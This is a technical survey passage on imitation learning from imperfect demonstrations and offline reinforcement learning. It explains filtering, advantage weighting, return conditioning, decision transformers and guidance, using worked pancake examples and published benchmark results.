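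The method also used information that a real user might lack, because Pan and colleagues set the share of all actions to treat as good to its true value, 10%. Raising this share to 15% on Ant cut the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and raising it to 20% cut the reward to 1,757. Lowering it to 5% did almost no harm.

### When skilled demonstrators look unskilled

ILEED scores about the same as plain cloning in most of that table. The mistakes came from a partly trained program with consistent habits, whereas ILEED expects mistakes to be random. (Its distance from LEOS-IL is a less fair comparison, because LEOS-IL also practices in the environment.)

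Consistent mistakes do the most damage when several demonstrators share them. Suppose there are four possible actions and the first is correct. An expert takes the first action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Three novices share a misconception, so they each take the second action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If this is the only situation in the data, the best fit under ILEED's model treats the novices' habit as the common policy and gives the expert a skill of zero. The learned policy then takes the correct action at most 10% of the time, while a policy simply cloned from all four demonstrators would take it 29% of the time. Data from other situations could raise the expert's estimated skill, provided the novices don't share mistakes there too.

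*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the same danger for methods that estimate confidence without labels, whose estimates tend to shift toward suboptimal behavior when it is the most common kind. LEOS-IL can handle a shared misconception if some demonstrators have it more often than others, because the expert's checks then show which kind of behavior is good.

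A learner can also mistake differences in style for differences in skill. Tangkaratt and colleagues distinguish demonstrators who are equally good but behave differently from demonstrators of unequal quality, and designed VILD for the latter. The learner may not be able to tell from the data which kind it has. Suppose two drivers always pass an obstacle on the left and a third always passes it on the right, which is equally safe. With four possible actions, ILEED's model fits this data best with a policy that always goes left and a skill of zero for the third driver. That policy is safe at the obstacle, but if the model assigns each driver a single skill level, the learner may also discount what the third driver does well elsewhere.

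Knowing who gave each demonstration does not prevent a learner from mistaking habit for skill. If two equally good cooks have different habits, a classifier can easily learn who made which dish, and LEOS-IL may treat one cook's habits as optimal and the other's as mistakes. Swapping the labels would only move the error from one cook to the other. Pan and colleagues did not test this case, because all their demonstrators mixed the same two programs. A record of which dishes turned out well would show that both cooks are worth copying.

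## What is gained by copying only the better behavior?

With such a record, the learner can discard the dishes that went wrong and clone the rest. This is filtered cloning, and it requires no estimate of who is skilled. A clone of all twelve pancake batches by Ana, Ben and Carla scores 6 out of ten. The four best batches are Ben's 10 and Carla's 9, 8 and 8. They contain 35 good pancakes out of 40, so a clone of those four scores 8.75. That beats the average cook and even Carla, who averages 8, but not Ben's perfect batch. (In this kitchen only the cook's actions matter. Where chance plays a part, the best results include some lucky ones.)

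Filtering whole trajectories throws away all of Ana's good pancakes and keeps five of Carla's bad ones. Filtering single actions instead keeps each action whose advantage is positive, whichever batch it came from. Here that means every wait on a wet pancake and every flip of a bubbling one. A learner that clones these actions scores 10 every time, which no cook does. It even learns from waits on pancakes that later burned, since the mistake came after those waits. But this method needs an advantage for every action, while filtering trajectories needs only one score per batch.

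### From a filter to a weight

A hard filter treats a slightly good action like an excellent one and drops a slightly bad one. A softer version keeps every action and gives the better ones more weight. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives these weights by balancing a higher average advantage against staying close to the recorded behavior.

In a given situation, let μ(a) be the share of the records in which the demonstrators took action a, A(a) its advantage, and π(a) the probability that the new policy gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) × ln(π(a)/μ(a)) over all actions, measures how far the new policy departs from the data. It is zero when the two agree. The learner should maximize

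Σ π(a) × A(a) − β × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/μ(a)),

where β sets the price of departing. The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

A(a) − β × ln(π(a)/μ(a)) − β − λ = 0,

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = μ(a) × exp(A(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Peng and colleagues start from a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, but they reach the same formula and then simply choose a fixed β.

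The learner doesn't have to estimate μ, because the records already contain each action in that proportion. It runs ordinary behavioral cloning and multiplies each recorded action's part of the loss by exp(A/β). With three actions and β = 1, this gives:

| Action | Share of the data | Advantage | Weight | Soft copy | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +1 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
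| 3 | 0.2 | +1 | 2.72 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

A plain clone has an expected advantage of 0, compared with 0.76 for the soft copy and 1 for the hard filter. The hard filter also departs further from the data, with a divergence of 0.69 compared with 0.33 for the soft copy. After subtracting the penalty, the soft copy scores 0.43 and the hard filter 0.31, so the soft copy is the better choice under the derivation's objective at this β. At β = 0.5, the soft copy's expected advantage rises to 0.96. As β falls toward zero, the soft copy takes only the best recorded actions, and as β grows, it approaches a plain clone.

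Lowering β is very different from lowering the temperature of a plain clone, though the two look similar. At temperature zero, the clone would always take action 1, the most common, and have an expected advantage of −1. Advantage weights can remove a shared error that the clone would repeat every time at temperature zero.

### Why better single choices improve the whole policy

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, shows how better choices in each situation add up to a higher return, even though they change which situations come up later. In the form that Peng and colleagues use, the new policy's return minus the old policy's return equals the sum, over the steps of a trajectory, of

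Σ π(a|s) × A(s, a),

averaged over the situations s that the new policy reaches. The advantages A are those of the old policy.

A cook who waits on half of the wet pancakes and flips 80% of the bubbling ones makes a good pancake 40% of the time. For this cook, waiting on a wet pancake has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and flipping a bubbling one has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A new policy that always waits on wet pancakes and always flips bubbling ones gains 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it makes a good pancake every time.

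If the expected advantage is not negative in any situation, the sum can't be negative, whatever situations the new policy reaches. With exact advantages, the hard filter and the exponential weights both meet this condition. But the old policy in the lemma is the pooled behavior in the data, so the lemma guarantees only that the copy will do at least as well as the average demonstrator. Whether it also outperforms the best demonstrator depends on the size of the gains and on how far that demonstrator is ahead of the average.

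The learner has reason to stay close to the data only because its advantages are estimates. If they were exact, it would gain the most by always taking the best recorded action. It estimates them from situations the demonstrators reached, but the lemma adds them up over situations the new policy reaches. The new pancake policy, for example, reaches a bubbling pancake twice as often as the old cook did. A policy that departs further from the data may reach situations with hardly any records, where its estimated advantages are mostly guesswork.

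The weights also magnify errors. Overestimating an advantage by 2 multiplies an action's weight by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.5. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can destabilize training.

### Where the advantages come from

The simplest way to estimate how much better an action was than usual is to take the return from that action onward and subtract a learned average for the situation. MARWIL, a method from 2018, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the method of Peng and colleagues, both do this. Reward-weighted regression, an older method, omits the subtraction. If typical returns are 10 in one situation and 2 in another, it gives actions in the first about 3,000 times the weight at β = 1, even if they were no better than usual for that situation. Peng and colleagues found that subtracting the average was crucial.

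*BAIL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compares each return with the best ones instead of the average. It fits a curve above nearly all of the recorded returns by penalizing the curve 1,000 times more for passing below a return than above it. It then clones the 25% of actions whose returns come closest to the curve. This assumes a deterministic environment, where a high return can't be luck. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that if the curve is too high in some situation, the filter may also discard every action recorded there.

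Judging an action by its recorded return also penalizes it for the demonstrator's later mistakes. A critic, a network that predicts the value of each action, can avoid this. It is trained by temporal differences, which move its prediction for an action toward the immediate reward plus its own prediction for the next situation. Waiting while a pancake is wet is then valued by how pancakes usually turn out once they bubble, even if this one burned. But training may require the critic to evaluate actions that nobody took. The recorded data can't correct those predictions, and their errors spread to the predictions for earlier situations.

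*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) combines a critic with exponential weights. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) use a critic with either hard or exponential weights, and they consider the exponential version equivalent to AWAC. They also explain that the choice of estimate matters because a method based on returns can favor a gamble with a 50% chance of a reward of 1 over a certain reward of 0.9.

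Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates unrecorded actions. Its baseline is an expectile, an average that counts underestimates more heavily than overestimates. In the three-action example, the ordinary average is 0, while an expectile that counts underestimates nine times as heavily is 0.8, close to the value of the best recorded actions. The critic learns from these optimistic baselines, so its values describe behavior that is better than average. The method then turns these values into a policy using the same exponential weights as AWR.

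| Method | How it estimates advantage | How it weights actions |
|---|---|---|
| MARWIL, AWR | Return minus the situation's average | Exponential |
| BAIL | Return compared with the best returns in similar situations | Keeps the top 25% |
| AWAC | Critic | Exponential |
| Critic regularized regression | Critic, minus its average or maximum over sampled actions | Hard filter or exponential |
| Implicit Q-learning | Critic, minus an expectile | Exponential |

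The estimate can matter more than the formula that uses it. Chen and colleagues compared five methods on 22 data sets of simulated movement. MARWIL beat plain cloning on only 13 of them, mostly by small amounts. BAIL had the highest average score on 18 in their table, although they claim 20. On one humanoid data set, BAIL scored 3,852, compared with 543 for cloning and 589 for MARWIL.

### When is a simple filter enough?

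Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, ran the crudest filter, which clones the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns, on a standard set of simulated running tasks. They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method that deliberately gives low values to actions the data doesn't support. On their scale, 0 is the score of random behavior and 100 that of an expert program:

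| Source of the data | Plain cloning | Top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| One half-trained program | 56.9 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| The training history of such a program | 26.9 | 59.7 | 77.1 |
| A half-trained program and an expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 99.1 |

Filtering helps when good and bad trajectories come from different policies. In the last row, it can discard the half-trained program's runs and clone the expert. The resulting score of 104 is far above the average demonstrator's but about equal to the best one's. When all the data comes from the half-trained program, there is no better demonstrator to select, and the program's best runs are much like its others, so filtering gains only about one point. Random data contains almost nothing worth keeping, and CQL does somewhat better on it by learning which of the random actions helped.

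Filtering can also leave too little data. In a kitchen task with a robot arm, Emmons and colleagues had a small set of human demonstrations that all completed every step. Cloning all of them scored 65, while cloning only the top 10% scored 4. The discarded demonstrations were just as good as the rest, so filtering shrank the dataset without improving its quality. On another set, where only some demonstrations completed the steps in order, filtering raised the score from 38 to 66.

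Wang and colleagues found the same tension when filtering by action. On a simple task, swinging up a pole on a cart, their hard filter scored 860, exponential weights 664 and plain cloning 386. On humanoid running, a much harder task, exponential weights scored 586, the hard filter 412 and cloning 382. The hard filter used only 10% to 12% of the recorded actions on that task. A stricter filter, which kept an action only if the critic rated it above the best of several alternatives, used 2% to 5% and scored 226, well below plain cloning. Where these methods beat cloning, part of their lead comes from also using the critic to choose among sampled actions at test time. Hard filtering therefore seems sensible when good behavior is easy to learn, and soft weights when the learner needs all the examples it can get.

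Staying near the data was still essential in that experiment. D4PG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the same kind of critic but was not constrained to stay near the data, did well on the easy tasks but scored 1 on humanoid running.

### When does full offline reinforcement learning win?

AWR calculates an action's advantage as if the demonstrators took over afterward, so it can undervalue the first step of a good plan. Suppose a moderate pan always makes a passable pancake, worth 0.5, while a very hot pan makes a perfect one, worth 1, if the cook flips it within seconds, and otherwise burns it, worth 0. The recorded cooks use each pan half of the time but flip fast enough in the hot one only 10% of the time. The hot pan is therefore worth 0.1 on average when they use it, which gives it an advantage of −0.2. An imitator that copies only actions with positive advantages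 will always choose the moderate pan, even though the hot pan would be better with a fast flip.

The same filter also learns to flip fast in a hot pan, because that action has a large advantage where it occurs. If the learner now recalculates the advantages for its improved policy, the hot pan is worth 1 and the learner switches to it. Full offline reinforcement learning repeats the improvement in this way, while AWR on a fixed data set makes only one step. (A filter that kept only perfect pancakes would also have found the plan, since 5% of the records contain the whole of it. CQL and its relatives can succeed even where the parts of a good plan are scattered over different trajectories.)

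Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied when the extra work is worthwhile. For tasks with a total return of at most 1, they prove that a clone falls short of the best policy by at most about

(C − 1) × H / 2 + S × H / N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the effective length of the task, S the number of situations and N the number of records. C is 1 if the data comes from the best policy and larger the worse the data covers that policy's behavior. More data shrinks the second term but doesn't affect the first.

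Filtering lowers C, but keeping a tenth of the data makes the second term ten times larger. With 50 situations, a length of 20, C = 1.05 and 10,000 records, the bound for plain cloning is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The bound for filtered cloning is 1 even if the filter reduces C to 1, and a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. With 100,000 records, the bounds are 0.51 for plain cloning and 0.1 for filtered cloning. These are worst cases, but they show why a filter needs a large data set.

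Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can do better than cloning when all the demonstrations are optimal. Rewards help when only a few situations are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to a narrow door. A clone has to reproduce the expert's exact route from limited data, while a learner with rewards can find out that most routes are fine and that only the door requires precision. A robot walking along a cliff edge has no such freedom, because every step requires precision.

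Their experiments support this, but only when CQL is carefully tuned. On 11 expert data sets, CQL without special tuning beat plain cloning once, tied once and lost nine times. After they tuned it using only the recorded data, it won eight, tied one and lost two. Emmons and colleagues had similar trouble when they ran CQL on a set of maze tasks, where it averaged 11.4 compared with the published figure of 50.6. Someone who can't tune carefully may well do better with a filter.

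Kumar and colleagues compared clones of a clean expert with CQL trained on the same amount of data from a noisy expert, whose records contain mistakes and recoveries. On three robot-arm tasks, the clones succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time, and CQL succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. CQL trained on the clean expert reached at most 51.9%, so the mistakes were valuable. The learner can use them to learn what to avoid and how to get back on course, provided that rewards mark them as mistakes. A filter that removed every failed attempt would discard this information.

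On Atari games with noisy data, a method that made a single advantage-weighted improvement also did much worse than CQL, even though Kumar and colleagues let it use test games for tuning. But repeating the improvement doesn't always help. In *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a many-step method restrained by a particular amount learns the same policy as a one-step method. The extra steps help only if the restraint is loose enough for the method to use them.

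Advantage weighting is still used because it is easy to add to cloning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses exponential weights to train one model on records from many tasks, and argues that these weights beat plain imitation when there are enough tasks and the advantages are small. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding competition. It applies the weights by loading better moments of the recordings more often, and limits the advantages to between −2 and 2, so the best moments appear about 55 times as often as the worst. The entry had many other components, so the prize is weak evidence that the weighting helps.

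### Judging a demonstration by its effect

Returns don't help much in choosing among robot demonstrations if all of them succeeded. Some may still be bad to copy, for instance if they rely on a delicate grip that a person can manage but the trained robot can't. Two methods from 2025 therefore judge a demonstration by what happens when the robot learns from it.

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and lets the robot try the task. It uses the robot's successes and failures to estimate which demonstrations are suboptimal, removes them and trains again. In simulation and on real robots, the resulting policies were more robust than those trained on the full set. The method needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds, although scores for parts of the task can help when it doesn't. Pruning may also reduce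 the range of situations the robot can handle, so the paper recommends it for the final stage of training rather than the broad training before it.

*CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example had counted slightly more. A demonstration has a good influence if giving it more weight would make the robot more likely to take the actions in its successful attempts and less likely to take those in its failed ones. The method can remove harmful demonstrations from an existing set or select useful ones from a new set. The experiments include simulated tasks and a real robot arm, and also test whether a data set curated with one policy helps a different one, the large pretrained robot model π0. This transfer matters because the estimates are specific to one learner, and a demonstration that hurts the performance of a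 small network might be useful to a larger one.

Both methods need the robot to practice, so they are not purely offline. But they use the practice only to choose among demonstrations, and the final policy still learns by imitation.

### Actions that nobody took

The soft copy multiplies an action's share of the data by a weight to get its new probability, so an action that no demonstrator tried keeps a probability of zero, however good it would have been. In the three-action example, an untried fourth action might have an advantage of +5, but no choice of β would give it a probability above zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the situations and actions can be counted, their method's policy improves on the recorded behavior and uses only recorded actions.

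A clone can still beat the best demonstrator using only actions that the demonstrators took. The clone that makes ten good pancakes in every batch combines the cooks' actions more reliably than any cook did. But if no cook ever turned down the heat, and every pancake came out slightly scorched as a result, filtering would only select the least scorched ones.

This limit is less strict for neural networks with continuous controls, because they can output a value between two recorded ones, but that value can be worse than either. If a filter keeps two good drives, one passing an obstacle on the left and one on the right, a network that can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles will center the curve between the two and drive into the obstacle.

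## Does asking a model for a high score produce one?

Filtering throws away most of the data, including much that a learner could use. Return conditioning trains on every trajectory, good or bad. It is ordinary behavioral cloning, except that the learner also gets the return that followed as an input. Ben's four batches of pancakes become examples of how to make 10, 2, 5 and 3 good pancakes. To use the resulting return-conditioned policy, someone has to enter a return, and they can enter a high one.

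### What a request does to the probabilities

As in advantage weighting, μ(a|s) is the share of action a in the records for situation s. Let P(R|s, a) be the probability that the demonstrators went on to earn exactly R after taking it. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model that receives a request for R takes action a with probability

π(a|s, R) = μ(a|s) × P(R|s, a) / P(R|s).

Requesting a return multiplies each action's share of the data by the likelihood of that return after the action, then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to one.

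Of the 200 pancakes by the careful cook and the beginner, half got a wait while wet, and 82 of those turned out good. Since 41% of all the pancakes turned out good, a request for a good one changes the probability of waiting to

0.5 × 0.82 / 0.41 = 1.

Once the pancake bubbles, asking for a good one raises the probability of flipping from 82% to 0.82 × 1 / 0.82 = 1. The model then makes a good pancake every time, compared with 41% of the time for the average demonstrator and 81% for the careful cook. When asked for a bad pancake, it always makes one, flipping 85% of them while wet and burning the rest.

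The formula has the same shape as the one for advantage weighting, with the likelihood of the return in place of exp(A/β). It can also remove a shared error, since a mistake that never leads to the requested return gets a probability of zero however common it is. (Where luck affects the outcome, a request for a high return can favor a gamble.)

When a task takes several steps, the target must fall by the reward earned at each step. After a request for 10 good pancakes and one success, the remaining target is 9. Suppose that actions have fixed consequences and that the model simply counts records. Then for any action the model takes, at least one recorded trajectory took the same action in the same situation and went on to earn exactly the remaining target. That trajectory continues from the situation the model reaches next, with the reduced target, so the model always has a record to copy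 and its rewards add up to the request. A request for 10 therefore produces Ben's perfect batch every time, well above Carla's average of 8.

A model that only counts records copies just the records that match the requested score, so it can do no more than filtered cloning. A neural network can do more, because what it learns from bad batches about recognizing a bubbling pancake also helps it when it is asked for a high score.

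### From commands to sequences

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed taking rewards as inputs instead of predicting them. The learner receives commands to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time. It creates training examples by relabeling its own past. For any two moments in its history, its action at the first is an example of how to earn the reward that arrived between them. A history of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

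Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) ran the first experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. One of their small examples shows why the time limit matters. One action earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns 2 points but unavoidably leads to losing 1. A request for 1 point in one step calls for the first action, and a request for 1 point in two steps calls for the second.

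Srivastava and colleagues started with agents that behaved randomly rather than with a fixed set of demonstrations. They trained the agents on their most rewarding attempts so far, requested returns between the average of the best attempts and one standard deviation above it, and added the results to the data. Across four simulated tasks, the method beat standard reinforcement learning algorithms on some and did worse on others. The trained agents also obtained higher returns when higher returns were requested, with a correlation of about 0.98 for one lunar-landing agent. Results were very inconsistent when the command was just another input to the network, so the researchers had to let it multiply other signals in the network, which made it harder for the command to have no effect on the agent's actions.

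Kumar, Peng and Levine developed a closely related method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They point out that a trajectory with a poor return is still a good demonstration of how to get that return. They conditioned the policy on either a return or an advantage. According to Emmons and colleagues, the paper's experiments suggested that conditioning performed well on recorded data only when combined with advantage weighting.

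### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to a transformer. Their network processes a trajectory as a sequence of tokens, three for each step:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and R̂ is the return-to-go, meaning the total reward from that step to the end. The network's input is the most recent K steps, or 3K tokens. At each situation token, the network predicts the action from that token and everything before it. The loss is cross-entropy for a fixed list of actions and mean squared error for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Training the network to also predict returns and situations did not help.

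To use the network, someone enters a target return and the starting situation. The network outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new tokens to the sequence and repeats. If the target is 90 and the first action earns 4, the next return-to-go is 86.

On Atari games, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 recorded steps, which was 1% of the training history of a game-playing program. In these scores, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer:

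| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain cloning | Cloning the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Each decision transformer score is an average of only three runs, and the Breakout scores varied widely. Still, the last column is good evidence for training on everything when data is scarce. Without the earlier steps in the sequence (K = 1), the decision transformer's score fell to 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer history may help the network identify which policy produced the actions.

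On the simulated running tasks from the D4RL benchmark, the benefit of asking for a high score depended on whether the data contained better demonstrations to imitate. With data from a single half-trained program, the decision transformer and plain cloning both averaged 61.4 across three tasks. With the training history of such a program, the decision transformer scored 62.0 and cloning 22.9. With a mixture of half-trained and expert data, they scored 100.8 and 58.7. So asking for a high score mostly helped the model imitate the better demonstrators, as filtering the data would.

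Chen and colleagues reported that the decision transformer averaged 74.7 across all nine data sets, compared with 63.9 for CQL, whose scores they took from an earlier paper. CQL came out ahead in the comparison by Emmons and colleagues described earlier, which used corrected versions of the data sets. It averaged 80.6, while cloning the top 10% averaged 74.0, about the same as the decision transformer.

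The decision transformer's largest improvement over its demonstrators came in a small three-room game, where reaching a door earns a reward only if the player picked up a key two rooms earlier. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A decision transformer trained on 10,000 random games succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL and 1.6% for plain cloning. But cloning only the successful games worked about as well, at 95.1%.

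The trajectory transformer, which Janner and colleagues introduced in the same year, also predicts future situations and returns. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) explains that this model converts each number in a trajectory into discrete tokens and chooses actions with beam search, which extends several promising sequences at once and keeps the best. Its method is therefore closer to planning than to answering a request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many later relatives, including multi-game decision transformers, which use one network for several games.

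### Requests beyond the data

If no demonstrator ever earned the requested return, the formula divides zero by zero, so the result depends on how the network generalizes. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of hitting a ball. If forces of 1, 2 and 3 sent the ball 10, 20 and 30 meters, a network that has learned the straight-line relationship will respond to a request for 40 meters with a force of 4, which nobody has tried. Return conditioning could therefore in principle go further than weighted cloning, which gives untried actions a probability of zero. But the relationship may not hold beyond the demonstrated range, and no action can satisfy a request for 12 good pancakes from a batch of ten.

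Schmidhuber suggested requesting as much as twice the highest reward ever achieved, but evidence that such requests work is limited. Chen and colleagues found that requested and obtained returns were strongly correlated on every task they tested. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could request a higher return than that of the best recorded game, and they describe the model as "sometimes" capable of extrapolation.

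Emmons and colleagues found a policy that could not even produce returns between those in its data. The data were recordings of a simulated walker, some controlled by a half-trained program and the rest by an expert one. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. Across all requests, the policy's returns matched one program or the other.

The most effective target isn't necessarily the return one wants. Emmons and colleagues chose targets by testing them in the environment, and their choices ranged from 40 to 110 depending on the data. Someone who has only recordings cannot run such tests, and Emmons and colleagues consider choosing the target an important open problem.

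### Which design choices matter?

Emmons and colleagues also tested whether return conditioning needs a transformer. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to predict the action from the situation and the desired outcome. On the D4RL running tasks, including those with random data, it averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the decision transformer.

Larger networks generally did better, which makes sense because one network has to represent both good and bad behavior. Some tasks needed dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit memorization. It usually helped on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations but hurt in other tasks. The error on held-out recordings was not a reliable way to choose the best settings. In the kitchen tasks, settings with nearly identical errors produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

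The choice of what to request mattered most. In some tasks, the user can request a goal, such as a location in a maze, instead of a return. To train for this, the learner relabels each action with situations the trajectory later reached.

| Tasks | Plain cloning | Requesting a return | Requesting a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 16.7 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Robot kitchen | 51.5 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

On the kitchen tasks, models asked for a high return lost almost all the performance that plain cloning achieved. Emmons and colleagues speculate that goals help because they contain spatial information. However, the comparison favors goals, because to set one the user has to know what earns the reward, for example that every kitchen subtask must be complete.

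### Asking for a better action

Instead of a return, the model can learn from a label that marks an action as better or worse than usual. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that this improves on the recorded behavior if the label's likelihood never falls as the advantage rises. Let f(A) be that likelihood. In any situation, the new policy's expected advantage is

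average of f(A) × A, divided by the average of f(A),

with both averages taken over the recorded behavior. Since f(A) never falls as A rises, the two cannot be negatively correlated. The first average is therefore at least the average of f(A) times the average of A. The average advantage of the recorded behavior is zero by definition, so the new policy's cannot be negative in any situation. By the performance difference lemma, its return is then at least that of the pooled demonstrators. As with advantage weighting, this doesn't guarantee that it will beat the best one.

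Requesting the label may still leave many poor actions in place, because poor actions sometimes succeed. Frans and colleagues therefore raise the label's likelihood to a power w:

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) × f(A)^w.

At w = 0 this is a plain clone, and w = 1 is ordinary conditioning. Suppose there are three actions and the label marks success:

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of success | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 3 |
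|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 26% | 3% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 42% | 82% |

The clone succeeds 38% of the time, the conditioned policy 52%, and the policy with w = 3 succeeds 72% of the time.

Frans and colleagues apply this power through classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. A diffusion or flow model starts with random noise and moves it in small steps toward a plausible output, here an action. Training omits the label from a tenth of the examples, so the network learns to predict the direction of each step both with and without the label. At each step, the program starts from the direction without the label and adds w times the difference between the two directions. The user can change w after training, while advantage weighting requires a new training run for each β.

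In simulated maze and robot tasks, guidance beat an advantage-weighted diffusion policy on 14 of 17 tasks, tied on one and lost on two, although both used the same estimates of value. On the square-nut task, with the better of two sets of human demonstrations, guidance succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the weighted policy. The theory does not explain all of this. The label in these experiments was whether the advantage was at least zero, so f(A) was either 0 or 1. Raising it to a higher power w should therefore have changed nothing, but changing w still helped.

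A second set of experiments asked the model to reach goals, which required no value estimates. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and reduced it on three, though many of the differences were small. In the largest point maze, the success rate rose from 4% to 30%. On some tasks, large values of w reduced performance, probably because the policy moved too far from the data.

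### Advantage labels on real robots

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used advantage labels on real robots. They call their method RECAP. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and failed attempts count as very long ones. If it estimates 100 remaining steps before a movement that takes 10 steps, and 80 afterward, the movement has saved 10 steps. If the robot instead drops a cup and the estimate rises to 150, the movement has added 60. The program compares the number of steps saved, called the advantage, with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input.

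The policy first trains this way on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. After further training on demonstrations of one task, the robot attempts it, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an expert takes over to correct a mistake, and those corrections always get the positive label. Both networks then train again on all the data for that task. When the robot is put to work, the policy always receives the positive label as input.

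Amin and colleagues set the equivalent of w to 1 by default. They found that strong guidance can push movements to the extremes found in the data and make the robot too aggressive. Raising the threshold makes the positive label more selective without this side effect.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues also report that RECAP clearly outperformed a standard policy-gradient method using the same robot data. But they compared RECAP with other versions of the robot's policy, not with the people who had operated the robot. The gains also depend on practice, success labels and corrections, so they can't all be attributed to the positive label.

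An attempt to isolate the label's contribution was inconclusive. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares another robot-training method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's advantage conditioning that omits the practice loop. Both methods started from the same model and used equal amounts of recovery data. The RECAP data came from ordinary attempts, in which severe failures were less common, while the other method's data came from deliberately caused slips and displaced objects. The paper concludes that neither method has been shown to dominate the other.

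*PrefPI* (2026) extends guidance to cases where people can say which of two behaviors they prefer but cannot score either one. It shows that these comparisons can replace the advantage label, and uses them to steer robot policies toward behavior outside their training data.

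## When does asking for a high score fail?

Suppose a safe action always scores 6, while a gamble scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. If a return-conditioned policy has learned perfectly from records of both actions, asking it for 10 makes it gamble every time, because only the gamble ever scores 10. A plain clone of demonstrators who chose each action half the time would average 4, so asking for the highest score halves the average result.

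The model has learned which action people took when they earned 10, but not how often that action earns 10. More data doesn't help, since the model's probabilities are already exact. Filtered cloning has the same weakness. Here the top 10% of the records are all winning gambles, so a model trained to copy them also gambles every time.

Requesting 6 would solve the problem in this example, but a gamble can pay the same as the safe action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always pays 1, while a gamble has a 50% chance of paying 1 and averages −2.5. If the demonstrators took both equally often, a third of the records with a return of 1 are lucky gambles. A policy asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

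In other cases no request works well. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where every return is 0 or 1. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 90% and a bad action returns 1 with probability 10%, but the demonstrators take the good action only 10% of the time and the bad one the other 90%. Successes from each action then make up 9% of all the records, so a policy asked for 1 chooses between the two actions at random. It averages 0.5, which is better than the demonstrators' 0.18 but worse than the 0.9 it would average by always taking the good action. A policy asked for 0 does even worse.

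### Requesting what the learner can control

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the policy always achieves the requested outcome if and only if knowing that outcome doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. A return of 10 fails this test because the gamble wins 20% of the time overall but 100% of the time in the records with that return. The outcome "the demonstrator gambled" passes because the gamble still wins 20% of the time in the records with that outcome.

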